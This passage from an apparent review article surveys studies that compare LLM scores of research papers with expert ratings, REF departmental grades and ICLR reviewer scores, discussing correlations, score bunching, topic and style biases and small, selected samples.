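Scores from different ChatGPT versions and inputs tended to agree more with one another than with the school's ratings. Noise in the ratings may explain some of this. The rest would come from something the ChatGPT versions share with each other but not with the reviewers, and averaging more runs or combining the two versions would not remove it.

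The study suggests that the school could use GPT-4o to break ties. The school had provisionally chosen all its articles at level 4 and needed some from level 3 to fill its quota, so it could take those with the highest scores. But the correlations come from differences between levels, so they are no evidence that GPT-4o can rank articles within level 3, where the school had no finer judgement to compare with. The study also suggests having someone reread articles whose score and rating differ widely. This is easier to defend, because if the score is wrong, the school loses only the time for one more reading.

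### GPT-5 Pro as an extra reviewer

*Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely experts agree with each other, which neither Thelwall's test nor the Sheffield study shows. It uses reviews from The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and the social sciences and publishes the results. The experts rate each paper from 0 to 100 overall and on six more specific criteria. GPT-5 Pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, scored each of 45 papers once, using the complete PDF and the same guidelines as the experts.

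For the overall rating, the rank correlation between two experts was 0.43, based on 37 papers. The correlation between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average was 0.52. Averaging the experts' ratings inflates that figure, so Klotzbücher and colleagues adjusted it to the level of a single expert and got 0.44. On this measure, GPT-5 Pro agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did.

The ordinary correlations are less favourable to GPT-5 Pro. Even without the adjustment, they are 0.57 between two experts and only 0.34 between GPT-5 Pro and their average. Ordinary correlations give more weight to papers with very high or very low ratings, and GPT-5 Pro differed most from the experts on those papers, tending to rate them closer to the middle. The sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval for agreement between experts runs from 0.13 to 0.66, so GPT-5 Pro could be clearly better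 or clearly worse than a typical expert.

Agreement also varied by criterion. For methods, GPT-5 Pro's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the experts' average, compared with 0.36 among the experts themselves. For open science, which covers practices such as sharing data, the figures were 0.13 and −0.03, so the experts had practically no shared judgement for the model to match. GPT-5 Pro also rated papers 17 points lower than the experts did for open science, although its overall ratings were six points higher.

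### Recommendations from biomedical experts

*Large language models for post-publication peer review*, which first appeared in April 2026, has by far the largest set of specialist judgements. They come from H1 Connect (formerly Faculty Opinions), a website where invited biomedical experts recommend published articles, rate each one Good, Very Good or Exceptional, and comment briefly on it.

The researchers set the models two tasks, both based on abstracts alone. The first was to classify articles as recommended or not, using 4,994 articles with at least three recommendations and 4,538 with none from the same issues of the same journals. The second was to predict the rating of articles with a single recommendation, using 15,000 articles, 5,000 at each rating. The researchers held back a fifth of each set for testing.

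The researchers tested eight models that write text, including GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek R1. Some runs used instructions alone, and others added six worked examples. The researchers also trained GPT-4o mini further on the remaining four-fifths of the articles, and did the same with seven older, much smaller models that sort texts into categories but do not write. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

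| Method | Recommended or not | Good, Very Good or Exceptional |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer | 53% | 35% |
| Eight models, instructions only | 54–69% | 33–39% |
| Best result with six examples (GPT-5) | 72% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini with extra training | 84% | 46% |

In the first task, extra training mattered more than the power of the model. PubMedBERT, a small model from 2021 built on biomedical text, reached 81% after extra training and easily beat GPT-5. Without extra training, most models recommended far too many articles.

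The models may have learned something other than quality in training, such as which topics H1 Connect's experts like to write about. The experts choose what to recommend, so an article without a recommendation may be one that none of them read. The 84% therefore partly measures how well the model predicts which articles the experts notice. The model could not have succeeded by recognising a prestigious journal, because the comparison articles came from the same journal issues.

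Performance fell sharply in the second task. With instructions alone, Llama 3.3 did slightly worse than if it had given every article the same rating. Without training, the highest rank correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.29, for GPT-5. The trained GPT-4o mini reached 0.36. These figures would probably be lower in real use, because Exceptional ratings are much rarer on the website than in this balanced sample.

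According to the study, abstracts may contain too little information for such fine distinctions, or the models may not yet be able to make them. Noise in the ratings could also explain the result, since only one expert rated each of these articles. If those ratings are as unreliable as the journal reviews that Bornmann and colleagues pooled, where the mean agreement was 0.34, even a model that matched the experts' shared opinion perfectly would correlate with the ratings at only about 0.58.

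The researchers also compared the models' answers with citation counts adjusted for field, year and type of document. In the first task, the experts' recommendations agreed with citations more closely than any model's did. In the second, GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of up to 0.45 with citations, which was higher than the experts' ratings had and well above GPT-5's correlation with the experts. GPT-5 may be good at spotting work that other researchers will use, or it may have learned about the famous articles in training, since the articles in the study date from 2010 to 2020. The study cannot rule out that GPT-5 had also seen H1 Connect's reviews.

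Repeated runs seemed to bring almost no benefit here. In a trial with 100 articles per task, taking the majority answer from ten runs improved accuracy by less than 0.003 on average. This is consistent with the earlier evidence for averaging, because the researchers set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the variation between runs, and a majority vote discards the fractional differences that make averages useful for ranking.

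### What the written reports contain

The models also write an assessment of each article, which can be compared with what experts wrote. In the Sheffield study, two of the researchers read 60 reports on 15 articles, one by a human and three by models for each article. They chose articles on which the models and the school had agreed especially well or especially badly. They first coded comments as positive or negative, but this did not show the differences, so they read the reports side by side and took notes instead. Their findings are therefore informed readers' impressions and are not based on counts.

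The human reports were more specific than ChatGPT's. They raised concrete problems and points that only someone in the field would know, and sometimes went beyond the REF criteria to praise clear writing or a thorough bibliography. ChatGPT's reports were long, general and repetitive, and one took 800 words to assess a 180-word abstract. The reports repeatedly raised matters such as sample size and generalisability. They also often borrowed REF phrases without explaining how they applied, such as "world-leading", which never appeared in the human reports.

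ChatGPT also gave unrequested advice. In one report that awarded the top score, GPT-4o recommended further analysis on much larger datasets. According to the study, people mostly ask such models to help improve a text, so the models tend to offer improvements by default. When ChatGPT had only the abstract, it sometimes criticised an article for leaving out details that were in the full text.

One article shows why the models have difficulty giving low scores. According to the school's review, the findings could be useful where the study took place but were unlikely to interest anyone elsewhere. Gemini mentioned limits to generalisability but still found "international excellence in addressing a crucial issue". Authors seldom write that their topic is unimportant. Reviewers know which topics matter to their field, but the models seemed to treat every topic as interesting.

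Some of the contrast arises because the documents had different purposes. Each human report was a summary of two reviews that the school's REF lead had written for a colleague, while the models had instructions to explain their scores in detail. That could explain differences in length and perhaps in tone, but it explains the lack of specific criticism less convincingly.

A model can write a report that resembles an expert's without judging papers as an expert would. In the H1 Connect study, Llama 3.3's comments shared the most words with the experts' comments and GPT-5's were among those that shared the fewest, but GPT-5 predicted the ratings much better. Comparing the criticisms is more informative than comparing the wording. Klotzbücher and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2 Pro, check how many of the experts' main concerns GPT-5 Pro had also raised. GPT-5 Pro raised nearly all of them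 on some papers, but on others it missed important ones or raised problems that the experts had not mentioned. Because a model also did the matching, people need to check these results, and the researchers had begun to do so.

### Small samples and selected articles

A sample of about 50 articles can show that a model does better than chance, but little more. With 58 articles, a correlation of 0.55 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.71. Distinguishing a model with a true correlation of 0.6 from one with 0.5 would take about 760 articles per model if they scored separate samples, and fewer if they scored the same articles.

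The articles are also far from random. Sheffield's staff had put forward what they considered their best work and then agreed to share the ratings. The Unjournal picks papers it thinks deserve evaluation, and every article in H1 Connect's rating task had already impressed an expert. Such selection narrows the range of quality and probably lowers the correlations. Thelwall's 51 articles had the opposite problem, because he deliberately included failures.

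The studies also cover a narrow range of subjects. Two are about information science, and the others cover health, the life sciences, economics and related social sciences. None includes physics, mathematics, engineering or history, where it may be much harder to judge an article's merit from its abstract.

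## Tests against the average grades of university departments

Few expert grades for individual articles are available, so researchers use the REF's published results instead. These show which department submitted each article and how well that department's outputs did on average. Researchers use the department's average as a stand-in for the article's own grade, and correlate the model's scores with these averages. Steven Hill, the director of research at Research England, suggested the idea, which made it possible to test models on more than 100,000 articles. According to *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025), every earlier science-wide test had also used REF 2021 articles. The tests' findings about differences between subjects are therefore based on articles from one country, which universities had picked as their best work.

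### What an average can stand in for

If a department's average is 3.2, all its articles count as 3.2, including any that the panel graded 2* or 4*. Ranking the department's 4* articles above its 2* ones therefore doesn't improve a model's agreement with these grades. Agreement improves only if the model gives higher scores to articles from departments with higher averages. Because those departments have more good articles, the test still measures how well a model scores articles, but only roughly.

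The test is blunter when departments' average grades differ less. Even a model that reproduced every panel grade would not correlate perfectly with the averages. Its correlation would be the standard deviation of the averages (counting each department once per article) divided by the standard deviation of the articles' grades. Researchers call this the theoretical maximum, and they can calculate it from the departments' grade profiles without knowing any article's grade. Its square is the share of the variance in grades that lies between departments. In Clinical Medicine the maximum is 0.226, so the share is about 5%. The other 95% lies between articles from the same department, and the test cannot show whether the model scores those differences correctly.

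In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) compared departmental averages with grades for individual articles in the six health and life science units. The individual grades were Thelwall's, from his study with Mohammadi, and covered 500 articles in each unit. Kousha and Thelwall correlated features of the abstracts, such as sentence length, with both sets of grades. In Clinical Medicine, sentence length had a correlation of 0.150 with Thelwall's grades and 0.039 with the departmental averages. In Psychology, Psychiatry and Neuroscience, the correlations were 0.075 and 0.000. Kousha and Thelwall conclude that the averages support the same inferences as individual grades. That conclusion seems too strong, because a weak correlation can disappear when averages replace individual grades, and Thelwall's grades may also differ from the panels'.

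### From 200 articles per subject to nearly all of them

*In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2024) was the first study to use the design in every subject. Thelwall and Yaghi took up to 200 articles from each of the 34 Units of Assessment, half from the departments with the highest averages and half from those with the lowest. GPT-4o mini scored each title and abstract 30 times. The rank correlation between its average scores and the departmental averages was positive in 33 units and negative in Clinical Medicine (−0.12). The positive correlations ranged from 0.08 in Philosophy, which could easily be chance with 200 articles, to 0.78 in Psychology, Psychiatry and Neuroscience.

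These figures are higher than they would be for a normal mixture of departments, because the top group typically averaged about 3.5 and the bottom group about 2.5. If grades within each department have a standard deviation of 0.7, which is plausible given the figure of about 0.75 for all REF 2021 outputs, a perfect model's scores would have a correlation of about 0.58 with these averages. If the sample instead covered all departments, and their averages had a standard deviation of only 0.2, the correlation would be about 0.27. The gap between the groups ranged from 0.27 to 1.67 stars and was widest in Psychology, which partly explains the correlation of 0.78 there.

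Thelwall and Yaghi estimated the maximum correlation for each unit by simulation. They drew grades at random from each department's published profile, assigned them to the sampled articles, calculated the correlation with the departmental averages, and repeated this 1,000 times. In many units, especially in health and science, GPT-4o mini's correlation was very close to the estimated maximum, and in three it was slightly higher, though within the margin of error. Thelwall and Yaghi consider it implausible that a small model reading abstracts ranked articles almost exactly as the panels did, as these results would imply if taken literally. They look for other explanations, which are also relevant to the later studies.

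Correlations were generally strongest in the health and life sciences, apart from Clinical Medicine, and weakest in the arts and humanities. Mathematics had the weakest correlation among the physical sciences and engineering, perhaps because its abstracts are too esoteric for the model or because the model treats pure and applied mathematics differently. GPT-4o mini also gave higher scores than the panels in the health and natural sciences, and lower scores in architecture and sport. Using the raw scores to compare a chemist with an architect would therefore favour the chemist.

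With such extreme groups, the study mainly shows that the model can distinguish work averaging 3.5 from work averaging 2.5. Thelwall later removed this limitation by using 107,212 articles from all departments, excluding only the 10% of articles with the shortest abstracts in each unit. GPT-4o's scores correlated positively with the averages in every unit except Classics, and 31 of the 34 correlations were statistically significant. The correlation for all subjects together was 0.420, but it can rise when a whole subject has both high grades and high model scores, even if the model cannot rank articles within that subject. In the unit that includes information science, the correlation was only about 0.2, compared with nearly 0.7 for Thelwall's 51 articles in the same field. He attributes the difference partly to the use of averages and partly to the wider range of quality among his own articles.

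Testing against departmental averages is better suited to comparing two indicators, because averaging weakens the correlations for both. In Thelwall's test, citation counts from early 2021, adjusted for field and year, had a correlation of 0.223 with the departmental averages, and counts from December 2024 had a correlation of 0.227. GPT-4o did better than the early counts in 26 units and better than the later ones in 21. Citations had a clear advantage only in Physics. The comparison would be unfair if one indicator reflected departments' standing more than the other did, but it suggests that GPT-4o's scores are worth considering where people now use citations, especially for articles too new to have any.

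Thelwall's study used models from 2024. Kousha and Thelwall later also used scores from GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, for 99,277 of the articles. They averaged these with the scores from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini because that combination had given the best overall ranking.

### The puzzle of clinical medicine

Thelwall and Yaghi suspected a mistake when they saw the negative correlation in Clinical Medicine, so they repeated the test on a partly different sample of 200 articles and got almost the same result. Restoring headings such as "Methods", which they had removed from the abstracts, changed the correlation only to −0.035. There were already signs that the sample was at fault. *Research evaluation with ChatGPT* (2024) found that ChatGPT's scores for medical articles rose with their citation counts, and suggested that the few departments in the REF sample might be unusual.

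In *Estimating the quality of published medical research with ChatGPT*, Thelwall, Jiang and Bath (2025) scored 9,872 articles, nearly all those in the unit, five times each. The correlation became positive with all three models they tried. These are ordinary correlations, not rank correlations. The last column divides each by the theoretical maximum of 0.226.

| Model | Correlation with departmental averages | Divided by the maximum |
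|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.123 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.134 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.153 | 0.68 |

It is tempting to read the last column as the correlation between the model's scores and the articles' own grades. The argument for doing so is that the correlation with departmental averages should be the product of two others:

r(model, department) = r(model, article) × r(article, department)

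Putting 0.134 on the left of the equation and 0.226 as the last term gives an article-level correlation of 0.59 for GPT-4o mini. That would make the result for Clinical Medicine, supposedly ChatGPT's worst subject, about the same as GPT-4o's results at Sheffield. The calculation also shows why the raw correlations for different subjects are hard to compare, since a subject whose departments are all alike will have a low correlation however good the model is.

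But the equation holds only if the model's scores are related to the department only through the article's grade. Among articles that the panel graded 3*, for example, those from strong departments must get the same average score as those from weak ones. Even a small difference matters because the maximum correlation with the averages is so low. If the true article-level correlation were 0.30, the equation would give a correlation of 0.068 with the averages. If the model also gave higher scores to the topics of stronger departments, this would need to add only 0.066 to produce the observed 0.134, and the estimate would then be twice the true value. The estimate can also be too low, if the model gives lower scores to the kind of work the strongest departments publish.

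The "maximum" is also not a real upper limit. A model that gave every article its department's average grade would have a correlation of 1 with the averages but only 0.226 with the articles' own grades. In Thelwall's study of all 34 units, the ratio exceeded 1 in one unit. He concludes that the assumption fails there, perhaps because ChatGPT is better at judging the quality of a department than that of a single article.

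The ratio of 0.59 is also less precise than one would expect from the number of articles. The published 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.134 is 0.114 to 0.153, which gives ratios of 0.50 to 0.68. The real uncertainty is larger because the articles come from 31 departments, so there are only 31 different averages to compare them with.

Department averages are the true REF results, so a department-level test needs no stand-in for them. The correlation between a department's average ChatGPT score and its average REF grade was 0.395, with a confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.66. This is higher than the article-level figure because random errors in the scores of single articles largely cancel out, but it is lower than one might have hoped with an average of more than 300 articles per department. Two universities did not fit this pattern. Warwick had the second-lowest REF average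 but the second-highest ChatGPT average, while Leicester had the highest REF average but the sixth-lowest ChatGPT average. The first study took its articles from these two extremes, which explains the negative correlation it found.

The two universities published in different kinds of journal. Leicester's most common journals were the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, two of the most prestigious in medicine, which together published 23 of its 81 articles. Warwick's most common journal was *eLife*, a general biology journal, which published 11 of its 78. Thelwall and colleagues therefore looked at journals too. Across the 100 journals with the most articles in the unit, ChatGPT's average score for a journal correlated at 0.495 with the average REF grade of the departments that had submitted its articles, but at −0.148 with the journal's citation rate. The *New England Journal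 of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ* received low scores, although all four are famous and highly cited.

One likely reason is how these journals write abstracts. An abstract in the *New England Journal of Medicine* typically ends with a plain statement of the result, such as that a daily dose of a drug lowered the risk of cardiovascular events in a certain group. Abstracts in *eLife* often add that the finding is new or has wide implications. A model that reads only the abstract may be responding to these claims, while a REF assessor can judge the importance of a medical trial from the full article. Medical articles are fairly short, so assessors may be more willing to read them in full.

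Another possibility is that ChatGPT undervalues research with direct consequences for patients, because authors don't mention the importance of these consequences when it is obvious to doctors. The word "patient" appeared in 47% of the abstracts with below-median scores and 28% of the others, and words related to genetics and cell biology were more common in the higher-scoring group. The lowest scores often went to trials with negative results. The lowest of all went to a trial of a cancer drug combined with radiotherapy, which concluded that the side effects ruled out further study. Such a result can spare patients harm and save other researchers from running a wasted trial. Repeating a trial in a new population can also be valuable without being original, but a model applying the REF's three criteria may overlook that value.

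Changing the instructions did not help. Thelwall and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to be a "draconian" assessor, allowed half points and added that research directly affecting human health is particularly valuable. The average score fell from 3.55 to 3.47, still well above the REF's 3.27, and the correlation fell from 0.134 to 0.117. They made all three changes together, so the effect of the sentence about health cannot be isolated.

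### Business papers and fitted grade boundaries

Fletcher, Khan and Fletcher (2025), in *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education*, used departmental results differently. They wanted grades as well as a ranking, to help universities choose what to submit to the next REF. They took 822 business and management papers that 11 institutions had submitted to REF 2021 and had GPT-4.1 mark the full text of each one five times, as a percentage, for originality, significance and rigour.

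They then used the published results to estimate the boundaries between grades. If an institution's profile showed 30% of outputs at 4*, they put the boundary between 3* and 4* just below the top 30% of its papers as ranked by GPT-4.1. They did the same for the lower boundaries and combined the results from the 11 institutions. Overall, a paper needed about 49% for 2*, 59% for 3* and 69% for 4*.

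If the boundaries are chosen afterwards, any set of scores, even random numbers, can reproduce a single institution's known profile. The scores can only be tested by checking whether different institutions need the same boundaries. Suppose GPT-4.1's marks had nothing to do with quality and were spread evenly between 50% and 70% everywhere. An institution with half its papers at 4* would then need a boundary of 60%, and one with a fifth at 4* would need 66%. If the marks did reflect quality, the better institution would have more papers with high marks, and one boundary would suit both.

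The boundary between 3* and 4* ranged from 63% to 77% across institutions, and the one between 2* and 3* from 56% to 63%. These are wide ranges when most marks fall between 50% and 70%, although two institutions account for much of the spread. Fletcher and colleagues suggest that the variation may measure bias in the human grades, and acknowledge that the argument is somewhat circular. Errors by GPT-4.1 would produce the same variation, and the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. A more informative test would have set the boundaries with some of the institutions and then tried to predict the profiles of the others.

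The sample also contained 18 papers that two institutions had each submitted, so GPT-4.1 had marked them twice as separate entries. For 15 of them, both marks fell in the same grade. Two of the other three crossed the boundary between 2* and 3*, which matters for funding. From this, Fletcher and colleagues infer about 90% confidence in selecting outputs with AI alone. But marking the same paper twice only tests whether the marks are consistent, not whether they reflect the paper's quality. GPT-4.1 also rated 11 of the 18 papers highly enough to give them 4* both times, which made agreement easier.

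The instructions put the divisions between grades at 25%, 50% and 75%, but GPT-4.1 rarely gave a mark below 40%. Fletcher and colleagues point out that the fitted boundaries of 49, 59 and 69 are close to the usual ones for student work in UK universities, and speculate that the model was following that convention. They regard this as an advantage, but it could equally mean that the model was marking the papers as it would mark good essays. They also propose, more modestly, using the spread of the five marks to pick out papers near a boundary for an extra human reading, which does not depend on the fitted grades being right.

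### Environment statements and journals

The REF panels also grade each department's research environment, which the department describes in a long statement covering its strategy, staff, funding, facilities and collaborations. Because each statement covers a whole department, a model's score can be compared directly with the panel's grade. Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, had GPT-4o mini score 1,872 statements five times each. The rank correlation between its scores and the panels' grades was above 0.7 in 14 units and between 0.6 and 0.7 in another 13. The highest was 0.79, in Sociology.

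These correlations are much higher than those for articles, but the task is probably easier. Kousha and colleagues cite *What is a high-quality research environment?* (Inglis, Gadd and Stokoe, 2024), which found that the topics departments wrote about accounted for about 59% of the variation in panel scores. Adding research income, doctoral degrees and staff numbers raised this to 69%. Income is also easy to find in a statement. In the unit that includes information science, GPT-5 scored 29 of the 58 statements at 3.5 or below and listed funding as a weakness in all 29.

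A statement usually makes it obvious which university wrote it, so the model and the panels could both be influenced by the university's reputation as well as by its plans and facilities. Earlier research found that members of the Russell Group, an association of large research universities, tended to get higher environment grades in 2014 even after allowing for income and size. If the model's scores and the panels' grades were both biased towards prestigious universities, they would agree more closely, and the correlation alone would not reveal the bias.

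GPT-5 did better than the older models in the information science unit, with a rank correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4o mini and 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But a newer model made almost no difference in Clinical Medicine, where GPT-4o mini reached 0.30 and GPT-5.1 reached 0.31. With 31 departments, neither correlation was statistically significant. GPT-4o mini gave 23 of those departments the top score, which the panel gave to only four. Medical departments have large budgets and expensive facilities, and the panel could compare them with one another, whereas the model read each statement alone and scored nearly all of them highly.

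Average scores can also be tested for journals. In *Journal Quality Factors from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Kousha (2024) averaged GPT-4o mini's scores for 100 articles from each of 1,300 journals. They compared the averages with official journal rankings from Poland, Norway and Finland, which are based wholly or partly on expert opinion. The correlation was positive in 24 of 25 fields, with a median of 0.641. Citation rates correlated about as strongly with the rankings in most fields. The main exception was mathematics, where ChatGPT's averages had a correlation of 0.82 and citation rates had none.

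Scores averaged by journal can correlate highly with journal rankings even when the scores for individual articles are very weak. If only 5% of the variation in article scores were between journals, the average score of 100 articles from a journal would still have a reliability of 0.84, by the Spearman–Brown formula. The model could therefore rank journals consistently but be nearly useless for choosing between two articles. The rankings are also judgements of journals, whose prestige may have little to do with the quality of a particular article.

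The journals that did not fit the pattern resemble the exceptions in medicine. The *Journal of Attention Disorders* had the lowest average in psychology, 2.59, although all three countries ranked it highly. Many of its abstracts start with the aim of the study and never explain why the topic matters outside research. In materials science, the *Journal of Natural Fibers* scored low, and its articles cover narrow, practical subjects such as dyeing silk with henna. Thelwall and Kousha think these styles and topics may have lowered the scores.

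### Whether the model recognises departments or their topics

The most serious objection to the departmental design is that a model's scores might match the departments' grades without the model judging the articles. For example, it could draw on the published results. The list of outputs and the departments' grade profiles are both on the REF website and may be in the model's training data. To use them to score an article, however, the model would have to link the title to a university in one file and that university to its grades in another.

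Thelwall's *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?* (2026) makes it very unlikely that GPT-4o mini scores an article by recalling how its department did. He gave the model the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021 and asked it to guess the journal, the year and the first author's institution. Even for the most cited articles of the year, it named any author's institution only 14% of the time, and for the eight individual journals he tested, the figure was below 10%. Its most common answer in several of the sets was "University of XYZ".

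The reassurance is weaker for newer models. GPT-4.1 named the right journal for 57% of the most cited articles, compared with 33% for GPT-4o mini, but named the right institution only 19% of the time. A model with web access can find the article by searching, as GPT-5 did in one example. Researchers will therefore need to switch off web search in future tests, and may need to repeat Thelwall's check for each new model.

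A model can favour a department without recognising it, because departments specialise and a preference for certain topics will raise or lower the scores of whole departments. The highest correlation in the first study, 0.78 in Psychology, Psychiatry and Neuroscience, may partly measure GPT-4o mini's preference for neuroscience. The top group came from Imperial College London and consisted mainly of neuroscience, such as a study of nerve regeneration in rodents. The bottom group included much more social science, such as a study of psychotherapists who worked remotely during the pandemic. GPT-4o mini often gave 4* to the first group and usually gave 3* to the second. In Clinical Medicine, a similar preference for laboratory science over patient studies favoured Warwick over Leicester and made the correlation negative.

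Style could have the same effect. Thelwall and Yaghi suggest that stronger departments may train their staff to present research well for the REF, or may attract people who make more ambitious claims. Their abstracts would get higher scores even if the articles were no better than others with the same grade. The later studies use every department, so one or two unusual universities cannot determine the result, but a preference that favours strong departments in general would still affect it.

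Using articles from a single department avoids part of the problem, because differences between departments cannot contribute to the correlation. The 58 articles in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* are therefore stronger evidence than a sample that small would usually be. GPT-4o's scores agreed moderately well with the expert ratings, although a preference for some topics within the department could still have raised the agreement. A stricter test would compare scores with REF assessors' grades for articles from the same department and specialism, in many subjects. Thelwall had private access to such grades for an earlier project, but they had to be deleted before the REF published its results in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared.

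## Predicting reviewers' scores, acceptance and later publication

The REF destroyed its expert scores for individual papers, but researchers can get such scores from conferences and journals that publish their reviews. The main source is the machine-learning conference ICLR, which publishes its submissions, including rejected ones, along with each reviewer's scores and the final decision. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from machine learning. Finance journals keep their reviews secret, but anyone can see which papers they publish, and citation counts are available in every field.

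Agreeing with reviewers, predicting the decision and identifying papers that turn out to be valuable are different tasks. Suppose reviewers dislike a paper because its method is unfashionable and the conference rejects it, but five years later half the field uses the method. A model that gave the paper a low score would have agreed with the reviewers and predicted the decision, but failed to identify a valuable paper.

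### Three platforms in 2024

Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), in *Evaluating the Predictive Capacity of ChatGPT for Academic Peer Review Outcomes*, had GPT-4o mini score 250 submissions from each of three platforms. F1000Research posts articles before inviting reviewers, who approve them, approve them with reservations or do not approve them. ICLR reviewers gave each 2017 submission an overall score. Reviewers for the journal *SciPost Physics* can rate validity, originality, significance and clarity separately. Thelwall and Yaghi turned each platform's guidance for reviewers into instructions for the model and averaged its scores over 30 runs. The table shows the rank correlations with the reviewers' average scores. For the full texts from *SciPost Physics*, it shows only how the correlation changed, based on the 104 articles with usable source files.

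| Platform and score | Title and abstract | Title and abstract, score requested last | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1000Research, recommendation | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| ICLR 2017, overall | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| *SciPost Physics*, validity | 0.25 | 0.16 | lower |
| *SciPost Physics*, originality | 0.25 | 0.18 | about the same |
| *SciPost Physics*, significance | 0.20 | 0.18 | about the same |
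| *SciPost Physics*, clarity | 0.08 | 0.05 | higher |

Thelwall and Yaghi chose papers to cover the range of reviewers' scores as evenly as they could, so these correlations are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary batch of submissions.

The failure on F1000Research is an extreme case of score compression. With full texts, the model's average score over 30 runs was exactly "approved with reservations" for 244 of the 250 articles. A three-option scale makes such uniform scores likely, so the result may reflect the scale as much as the model's ability to judge the articles.

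At ICLR, full texts gave a higher correlation than abstracts, unlike in Thelwall's test on his own articles and in Zhou, Chen and Yu's earlier test on the same conference. In physics, the full text seemed to make validity harder to judge, perhaps because the model handled the mathematics or the typesetting code badly. The model gave no score in 4% of attempts, and in one reply it treated an article as a list of typesetting commands and gave it the lowest mark for originality. The correlation of 0.25 for originality doesn't show that the model can judge originality itself, because reviewers who rated an article highly on one dimension tended to rate it highly on the others. A rough estimate of overall quality would be enough to produce that correlation.

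The reviews had been public for years, so GPT-4o mini may have been trained on them. Thelwall and Yaghi call this a major limitation but find some reassurance in the failure on F1000Research, where the reviews were also public. This reassurance is limited because a model could retain information about well-known machine-learning papers but none about obscure articles elsewhere.

### Newer models and the rating scale

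Later models still bunch their ratings. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 mini review 991 submissions to ICLR 2023 and 450 to the 2022 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, another large machine-learning conference. Although they gave the model a sample paper for every possible rating and told it to be critical, its ratings were mostly between 5 and 8. The model's average rating was 6.86, compared with 5.70 for the human reviewers.

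On average, GPT-5 mini's ratings were 2.48 points too high for ICLR papers that reviewers had rated 3.5, and 0.34 points too low for papers they had rated 7.5. The model did distinguish between the two groups, but its average ratings were about 6.0 and 7.2, a difference of about 1.2 points compared with the reviewers' four. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model overrates weak papers but judges strong ones more accurately. Compressing the range of scores would be enough to produce this pattern, since a model that gave every paper a 7 would also overrate weak papers and be close to the reviewers' ratings for strong ones.

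Such ratings would make very poor acceptance decisions if a conference used them directly. Zhu and colleagues set the threshold for acceptance at 5 because reviewers had scored at least 95% of the papers accepted as posters above that. GPT-5 mini rated only 21 of 500 rejected papers below 5. However, the threshold is lenient, since nearly every accepted paper exceeds it, and it was based on the reviewers' scale, not the model's. The model's ratings also changed with its instructions. Half were 8s when it had the sample papers and two thirds were 8s without them, but only 7% were 8s when the instructions asked for a tough evaluator.

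Bunching can make a model look better than the reviewers. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared three models with the reviewers of 504 ICLR 2026 papers. For each paper, the researchers set one reviewer aside and measured how far that reviewer's score and the model's score were from the other reviewers' average. They rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1 and subtracted the distance from 1, so a higher result means closer agreement. The result was 0.882 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.835 for the reviewers set aside, 0.811 for GPT-5.5 and 0.791 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

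A system that ignored the papers could do as well as Claude on this measure. If the papers' average scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points on a ten-point scale, giving every paper the overall mean would produce an average error of just under one point and a result of about 0.90. *Paper Circle* (2026), which tested four set-ups of open-weight models on 50 ICLR 2024 papers, shows that a system can have small errors and still rank papers poorly. Many of the set-ups' errors were moderate, but their correlations with the reviewers' scores were generally below 0.25.

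Other small tests have produced very different correlations. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on 50 ICLR papers. The best model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the reviewers' average scores, but the correlation for at least one other model was practically zero.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) made the fairer comparison, with one reviewer at a time, on 60 ICLR 2026 papers. GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.26 with a single reviewer's, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.12. Two human reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.14 in this sample and 0.18 across the whole conference. GPT-5.1 therefore agreed with a reviewer at least as well as another reviewer did, though 60 papers are too few to be sure. If reviewers' scores correlate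 at 0.18 with each other, the highest correlation any model could reach with a single reviewer is about 0.42.

The scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude correlated with each other at 0.49. Like the ChatGPT versions in the Sheffield study, the two models seem to have something in common in their scoring that the reviewers do not share. Both also scored higher than the reviewers, averaging 7.3 for GPT-5.1 and 6.1 for Claude compared with 4.3 for the reviewers, despite instructions to apply "incredibly high standards".

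### Accepted, rejected and outstanding papers

ICLR chooses a few accepted papers for oral presentation, and the rest appear as posters. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, tested whether models can distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones and oral papers from posters. They took 100 oral papers, 100 posters and 100 rejected papers from ICLR 2026, matched them by topic and removed all signs of the decision from the files. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose training data ended before the submission period, each reviewed every paper once without web search. The table shows the median ratings.

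| Rater | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Reviewers' average | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |

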